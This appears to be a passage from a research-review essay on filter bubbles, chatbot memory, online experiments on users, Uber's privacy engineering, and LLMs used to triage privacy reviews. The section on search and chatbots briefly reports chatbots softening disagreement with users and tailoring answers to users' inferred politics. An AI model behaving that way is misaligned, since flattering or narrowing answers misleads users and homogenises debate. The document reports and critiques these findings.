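A newer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), had more success. It tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 social media users, recruited between July and October 2024. Four were designed to reduce polarization, and the fifth to increase people's knowledge of the news. Three of the ten outcomes chosen in advance changed significantly. Polarization fell, and the algorithms also affected how positive users' experiences were and how much time they actively spent on the platform. Other outcomes, such as political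 knowledge and empathy between political groups, did not change significantly. So ranking can affect attitudes, at least when it is designed to.

It is less clear that showing people more opposing views helps. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) reports that in field experiments, exposure to the other side has sometimes reduced hostility and sometimes had little effect. In the paper's mathematical model, such exposure can push people further apart, though no part of the model has been fitted to data.

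These experiments test whether a feed changes people's attitudes, whereas Bozdag and Facebook measured what people see. Finding no effect on attitudes does not show that the feed was diverse, and a liberal or an agonist could object to a narrow feed even if it changed nobody's mind.

### Search and chatbots that remember their users

Search engines were Pariser's leading example, but research on search is increasingly about chatbots that look things up and write the answer. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) cites earlier research that found an echo chamber effect when people searched the web with a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can read, classify and write text. It also warns that a chatbot that repeatedly softens its disagreement with a user may have much the same effect as a one-sided feed.

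Several chatbots now also keep a memory of earlier conversations. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who likes high-protein food and asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has started to enjoy vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggests chicken and vegetable rolls, tofu stew, an omelette and beef salad. It has applied the parent's preference to a question about the child, and it leaves out most ordinary vegetable dishes.

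To find out how common such narrowing is, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, took preferences from 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and wrote open-ended questions on related topics. They put each question to six models ten times, with and without memory, and grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user. They calculated the Shannon entropy of the groups without dividing it by the maximum. Across five memory systems, entropy was on average 34% lower than without memory. With memory, all ten answers were essentially the same for about a third of the questions, compared with 6% without it.

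Models that received the entire conversation history instead showed hardly any loss. Tan and colleagues conclude that much of the narrowing comes from the way memory systems process what users have told them. The models may also have given the preference less weight because the full history contained many unrelated conversations. The size of the effect also depends on the questions, which the researchers chose because they normally produce varied answers. Many were about science, art or literature, so the 34% is not an estimate of lost political diversity.

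*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers, even on seemingly unrelated topics, varied with the political leaning it could infer from a user's instructions or memory. It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 volunteers. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, which recalls Pariser's complaint about filters that users never chose. But only 151 memories contained the kinds of data that European law treats as especially sensitive, and about 2% of those, or roughly three memories, concerned political opinions.

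Turning memory off would not guarantee diversity either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which heavy use of LLMs led to almost 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. If everyone uses a model with the same tendencies, public debate may become more uniform even as each user gets a balanced answer.

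So far, the evidence that personalization narrows what people get is stronger for chatbots with memory than for social media feeds, where friends and users' own choices explain a good deal of what people see. Little is yet known about whether the chatbots' narrower answers also change people's political views. Entropy has the same weakness for chatbots as it had for Twitter, because it measures how varied the answers are but not whose views are missing.

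### The argument over experimenting on users

To find out how a filter affects people, researchers usually have to change it for some of them. In the emotional contagion experiment that Bozdağ and Puschmann wrote about, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. It hid only a small proportion of their friends' emotional posts, and users' own posts then shifted slightly towards the mood of the posts they still saw. The researchers defended the study by saying that the hidden posts remained available on friends' pages, that no one had read the posts for the study, and that Facebook filtered the feed anyway.

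The last point did not reassure critics, since most users did not know how the feed worked and could not control it. Few accepted that agreeing to Facebook's terms of service amounted to informed consent. Jeffrey Hancock, one of the researchers, thought it unrealistic to ask permission for every online experiment and proposed telling people afterwards. Some defenders argued that asking first would change how people behave and so spoil the results. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann replied that if this were a good enough reason, no study would need consent.

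Others argued that experiments are unavoidable. Christian Rudder, president of the dating site OkCupid, said that people who run websites don't really know what they are doing and learn by testing. His company had told some pairs of users that they were a 90% match when its algorithm rated them a 20% match. Howell, a critic, answered that OkCupid was knowingly giving people bad matches if it believed in its algorithm, and advertising dishonestly if it did not.

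People also disagreed about whether such studies benefit the public. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer pointed out that companies study their users anyway, and that punishing those that publish leaves everybody worse off. Bozdağ and Puschmann take the risk to open research seriously, but they doubt that what benefits science automatically benefits society. Much of what such studies reveal is about how people behave on Facebook. They also mention a 2010 experiment in which Facebook's messages about voting raised turnout by an estimated 340,000 votes, and note critics' worry that a platform able to do this could also favour a candidate.

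To judge online experimentation as a whole, Bozdag and Puschmann use conditions that van de Poel, one of Bozdag's promotors, had proposed for introducing risky technologies into society. These include that there is no good alternative, that subjects can influence or stop the experiment, that vulnerable people are protected, and that the scale increases gradually. They find that online platforms often meet none of these conditions. They see scale as what is new about online experiments and think the ethical principles should stay the same, so they ask for openness and explicit consent.

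They hold well-meant experiments to the same standard. For instance, the researchers who rebalanced Bing's political results did not tell users during the experiment or afterwards. All participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* had agreed to take part, which shows that such experiments can be done with consent. However, it was much smaller than Facebook's experiment, and people who volunteer for a study of their feeds may react differently from other users.

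## Privacy engineering at Uber and the use of AI in privacy reviews

As a researcher, Bozdag studied platforms from the outside, so he could see what reached users but not how the companies made their decisions. In his talks from Uber, he describes a company from the inside and addresses the more practical problem of how a small team of privacy specialists can keep up with thousands of software developers.

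### Reviewing software that keeps changing

In *Privacy at Speed*, a talk at USENIX's Enigma conference, Bozdag (2020) argued that many privacy-by-design strategies assume the older "waterfall" method of building software, in which a team specifies, designs, builds and releases a product, in that order. Privacy specialists can study the design and agree on protections before anyone writes code. The developers then carry out the plan and hope the protections are enough.

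Agile teams release small changes often, watch how people use them and adjust. They often have little documentation and no overall design to study, and privacy analysis is slow compared with development. Features also interact, because large companies now build their products from microservices, small programs that each do one job and exchange data with the others. Bozdag warned that every feature may pass its own review while the service as a whole still falls short on privacy.

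For example, one team might store trip routes under random codes instead of names to study traffic, while another stores customers' names and payment times to handle refunds. A reviewer could reasonably approve each dataset. But if a third team then matched the two by time, the company would have an unreviewed record of where named people travelled.

Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso (2020), in *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, reached a similar conclusion the same year by examining academic research. Of the methods they found for building privacy into software, 66% assumed a single program under one organisation's control, and 75% assumed waterfall development. Only one work explicitly acknowledged that handling changes during development was an open question.

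The main example is a company that wants to bill drivers for using roads without learning where they drove. In practice, the company probably rents storage from one supplier and has another calculate the bills, instead of having one team write a single program. The number of requests it sends these suppliers may reveal how many customers it has. It can hide this by adding dummy requests, at a rate that suits the suppliers' speed. If a supplier later moves to a cheaper, slower plan, the company must either serve its customers more slowly or send fewer dummy requests, which weakens the protection even though nobody has changed the feature that the reviewers approved.

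This goes further than Bozdag's warning, since it means that reviewing every new feature would not be enough even if the reviewers had time. It also independently supports his diagnosis. Although Gürses worked partly at Delft, none of the evidence comes from Uber. However, Kostova and colleagues left out books and industry white papers, so they show only that published academic methods lagged behind practice. Companies may have had better methods.

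To address the difficulty of describing the system at Uber, Bozdag began with data classification and a data inventory, according to the chapter list in Class Central's *Privacy by Design for Agile Development*. This makes sense if the software changes too fast for anyone to map, because the company can still try to track what personal data it holds and where.

### Why encryption is not enough

In *Privacy Architecture*, a guest lecture at Delft, Bozdag (2022) said that people mistake several things for privacy, including GDPR compliance, legal work and security. Security keeps data confidential, accurate and available, whatever the data are about. A company could use the best encryption and strict access controls and still treat its customers badly, for instance by keeping their data forever or using the data for a purpose it never mentioned. His principles therefore include expiry dates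 for data, limits on what the data can be used for, collecting as little as possible, and people's rights to see, correct and delete their data.

Personal data also include more than most people expect. Names and phone numbers identify someone directly, but Bozdag counts battery readings as indirect identifiers. Websites could once use the browser to read a battery's level, to two decimal places, and the number of seconds until it would be empty or full. The level alone has about a hundred possible values, so many phones will share it. Far fewer will have a level of 0.43 and exactly 8,940 seconds left. If two websites read the same pair of values at almost the same moment, their operators can guess that both visits came from the same device. If the visitor has logged in to one site, the other site's supposedly anonymous record may then be linked to a named person.

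Bozdag then said that engineers can choose not to collect something, store it less precisely, add noise or keep only totals. They can also separate data by use, since an analyst counting trips doesn't need anyone's email address, but someone investigating an accident might need the exact location. Encryption is another measure, though he noted that it can slow a system down.

He also warned students about dark patterns, interfaces that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. One is the "roach motel", which is easy to get into and hard to leave. This is close to his older complaint about hidden filters, because in both cases the design has already narrowed the choice the user appears to have.

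### Following one account deletion

Deleting a customer's data was complicated because Uber had more than 100 million users in 71 countries and ran thousands of microservices, many of which could hold part of that customer's record.

In the design that Bozdag presented, when a rider closes her account, a central "deletion orchestrator" passes the request to the microservices connected to it, and each one deletes the rider's data from its own data store. Downstream services and data warehouses that received copies must then delete them too. This works only if the team behind each microservice has connected it to the orchestrator and tagged its data to show which are personal and whose they are.

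If an engineer copied some trips into a new table for an experiment and never tagged it, the orchestrator could not find the rider's data there. Her trips would presumably remain in the table, and Uber might tell her in good faith that they had been deleted. Bozdag told students to ask whether all data are tagged, but this can't be determined from the tags alone.

Tagged data can also be hard to delete. Bozdag's example is a table of measurements in Cassandra, a database that spreads very large amounts of data over many machines. The table's key is the device each measurement came from, and the user's ID is an ordinary column. Cassandra looks up records by key, so it can't directly delete everything belonging to one user. Someone has to find out which devices that person used, or design the table differently from the start. Cassandra also at first only marks data as deleted and erases it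 later.

The company should keep some records. Tax law may require it to keep receipts, and it may need other records to investigate a safety complaint, detect fraud or keep its systems secure. So for each kind of data, someone has to decide whether an exception applies and for how long. The company could use "fraud detection" to justify keeping a great deal of data, so it helps to separate data by use. If the company keeps the rider's trips for a safety investigation, its business analysts should no longer have access to them.

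The same problems arise when a user asks for a copy of her data, since Uber has to find all of it before exporting it. Bozdag also wants data to expire when the company no longer needs them, even if nobody asks for their deletion. This would limit the damage from a forgotten table, but only if someone had set an expiry date on it.

Other companies describe similar difficulties. In USENIX's *PEPR '24 Conference Program* (2024), for a conference of privacy engineers, Diogo Lucas of the payments company Stripe says that deleting one record from a million datasets can be harder than deleting a million records from one. Stripe also uses an orchestrator, together with software that detects sensitive data, which could help with untagged tables. Engineers from Meta spoke about tools that trace data flows within a company. Every such tool may miss some flows and report others that don't exist, so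 the engineers proposed a common way to measure these errors.

Talks like these are good evidence that the problem is real, because the speakers work with systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and companies with quite different products report much the same trouble. The talks are much weaker evidence that the solutions work, because speakers choose what to present and their employers have reputations to protect. Nobody in Bozdag's audience could check how many of Uber's microservices had joined the orchestrator, or how often a deletion left data behind. In his thesis, he had reported the complaint that outsiders could not reproduce Facebook's study of its own feed, and the same complaint applies here.

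### Language models as a first filter

Companies often carry out a technical privacy review before the better-known privacy impact assessment, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *How to Achieve Privacy by Design With a Technical Privacy Review*. The impact assessment is a formal document that sets out a system's privacy risks and what the organisation will do about them.

Uber and HERE Technologies, a digital mapping company, had more projects than their privacy reviewers could handle. *Automating Technical Privacy Reviews Using LLMs* (Bennati and Bozdag, 2024) describes how both companies used LLMs for triage, the step that decides which projects need a review. Mistakes in triage can waste reviewers' time on harmless projects or let risky ones reach customers without a review. Poor documentation makes both mistakes more likely, so the models also checked whether a project's documentation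 was complete.

The most accurate approach they reported used prompts built as decision trees. Asking a model directly whether a project is risky leaves "risky" open to the model's interpretation. A decision tree replaces this with a series of more specific questions. The first might be whether the project uses personal data at all, followed by whether it uses them for a new purpose and whether any data leave the company, with each answer determining the next step. With GPT-4, these prompts reached up to 90% accuracy, "but with high costs".

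Accuracy is a poor guide to how many risky projects get through. The numbers in this table are invented, and assume that 50 out of 1,000 projects are risky:

| | Cautious model | Lenient model | Every project rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky projects caught | 48 | 20 | 0 |
| Risky projects missed | 2 | 30 | 50 |
| Harmless projects sent to reviewers | 98 | 70 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 95% |

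The cautious and lenient models are equally accurate, but the cautious one misses 2 risky projects and the lenient one misses 30. Rating every project low-risk is more accurate than either model, but it makes the review pointless. The lenient model would appeal to a busy team because it sends them 90 projects instead of 146.

Bennati and Bozdag acknowledged this problem, listing missed risks among the things to weigh against cost. But the 90% means little without knowing what share of projects were risky and how many of those the models missed. They also measured accuracy against human reviewers' labels, so a model with the same blind spots as the reviewers would score well. People could review a random sample of the projects that the model rated low-risk to look for missed risks.

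They were less hopeful about using LLMs beyond triage. In 2024, they found the LLMs of the time unsuitable for carrying out full reviews or fixing problems without supervision, because the models struggled to reach factual and logical conclusions.

### Later tests and wider use

Other researchers have since tested LLMs on privacy work that outsiders can inspect. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, found that models were good at extracting information from privacy policies but weaker at answering questions about privacy. They did not test the models on real privacy reviews.

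In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) compared the privacy risks and protective measures listed by five LLMs with those written by experts at US federal agencies. They collected 499 privacy impact assessments published by the agencies and kept the 73 in which they could cleanly separate the description of the system from the analysis of its risks. They gave each LLM only the description and asked for up to ten risks and ten measures. Another model then judged which of these matched what the agency's experts had written.

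The best model was GPT-5.4-mini, told to reason step by step. On average, 44% of the risks it listed matched one of the agency's, and it found 42% of the agency's risks. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.40 for risks and 0.42 for protective measures, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparing each assessment with that of a different, randomly chosen system gave a score of about 0.19, so the model did much better than it would have with generic privacy vocabulary alone.

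Across all five models, the reviews overlooked 30.5% of the risks involving security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91.2% of those involving people's ability to see, correct or challenge their records. In Delft, Bozdag had tried to teach the difference between these two kinds of risk. A company that relied on these models might check its encryption carefully but never notice that customers could not correct mistakes in their records.

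Zheng and colleagues conclude that current LLMs are not yet suitable for automating formal assessments. Their results support this for the models they tested, but GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and the other four have at most 14 billion parameters, so the study is a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do. They also suggest that larger models alone will not solve the problem, but their direct evidence on size is a comparison of one 7-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, which is too narrow a range to settle the question. The scoring may also be harsh, since a model is marked wrong when it identifies a genuine risk that the agency's experts overlooked.

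The 0.40 isn't comparable to the earlier 90%, because sorting a project into one of two groups is easier than naming each of its risks, and the studies used different models and documents. The benchmark results are compatible with Bennati and Bozdag's view that LLMs are more useful for triage than for full reviews, but the benchmark doesn't test that view.

Meta has gone further than triage. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, from internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which people had until recently done almost entirely by hand. A former executive warned that this would create higher risks. The 90% figure does not measure how accurate the automated assessments are.

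In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes a system that finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documentation and catches possible problems before launch. He says it makes reviews faster and more accurate and strengthens experts' decisions. He is responsible for the programme, so his account is best read as a description of what Meta wants the system to do. Outsiders would need to know how many serious problems the system misses to judge whether it works, and the same is true at Uber.

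### Standards, AI suppliers and his views on AI

Bozdag has also worked on industry-wide guidance. His 2020 conference biography lists him as a member of the working group for what became ISO 31700, an international standard on privacy by design. The biography for his 2024 talk with Bennati says he helped create the standard and the *AI Security and Privacy Guide* of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security. Neither biography says which parts he wrote, and Debra Farber, a privacy consultant, is also credited with helping to create ISO 31700.

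A standard may not change much in practice. Kostova and colleagues found that earlier privacy engineering standards rarely mentioned specific privacy-protecting technologies. The standards mostly dealt with organisational failures, such as not following a policy, and gave engineers little help in deciding what to build. Kostova and colleagues did not examine ISO 31700, so their criticism may not apply to it.

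Bozdag's public statements about AI are mostly about privacy and how companies should manage it. *Privacy Design Patterns for AI Systems* (Farber, Bozdag and colleagues, 2024) was a panel discussion on legal duties, the privacy risks of LLMs and techniques for training models without exposing personal data. The published summary describes the panel's topics but does not attribute opinions to individual speakers, so it does not show what Bozdag thinks about them.

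In August 2023, Farber interviewed Bozdag and Bennati on *The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast* about anonymizing location data, integrating third-party deletion tools into a company's systems, and what to require of LLM suppliers. Bozdag recommended that listeners read the US Federal Trade Commission's letter demanding information from OpenAI. The episode also covered HERE's use of Privado's code scanner. Privado advertised on the podcast and Farber advised the company, so listeners had reason to treat that part with some caution.

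His main writing since 2025 is his book with Bennati. The book's cycle of repeated reviews suits software that keeps changing. He does not seem to have taken a public position on wider dangers from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, reviewed large AI providers' policies, including those on deletion, as of September 2025. When its human reviewers had read a conversation, Google kept it for three years, even if the user deleted it. Anthropic did not support deletion on request for paying API customers, though business customers could get agreements under which it retained no data.

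Suppose a company sends a rider's complaint to such a supplier for a summary, and the rider later closes her account. The company's orchestrator can delete its own copy, but the supplier's rules govern the supplier's copy. The contract would have to cover what happens to that copy before the company sent any complaints.
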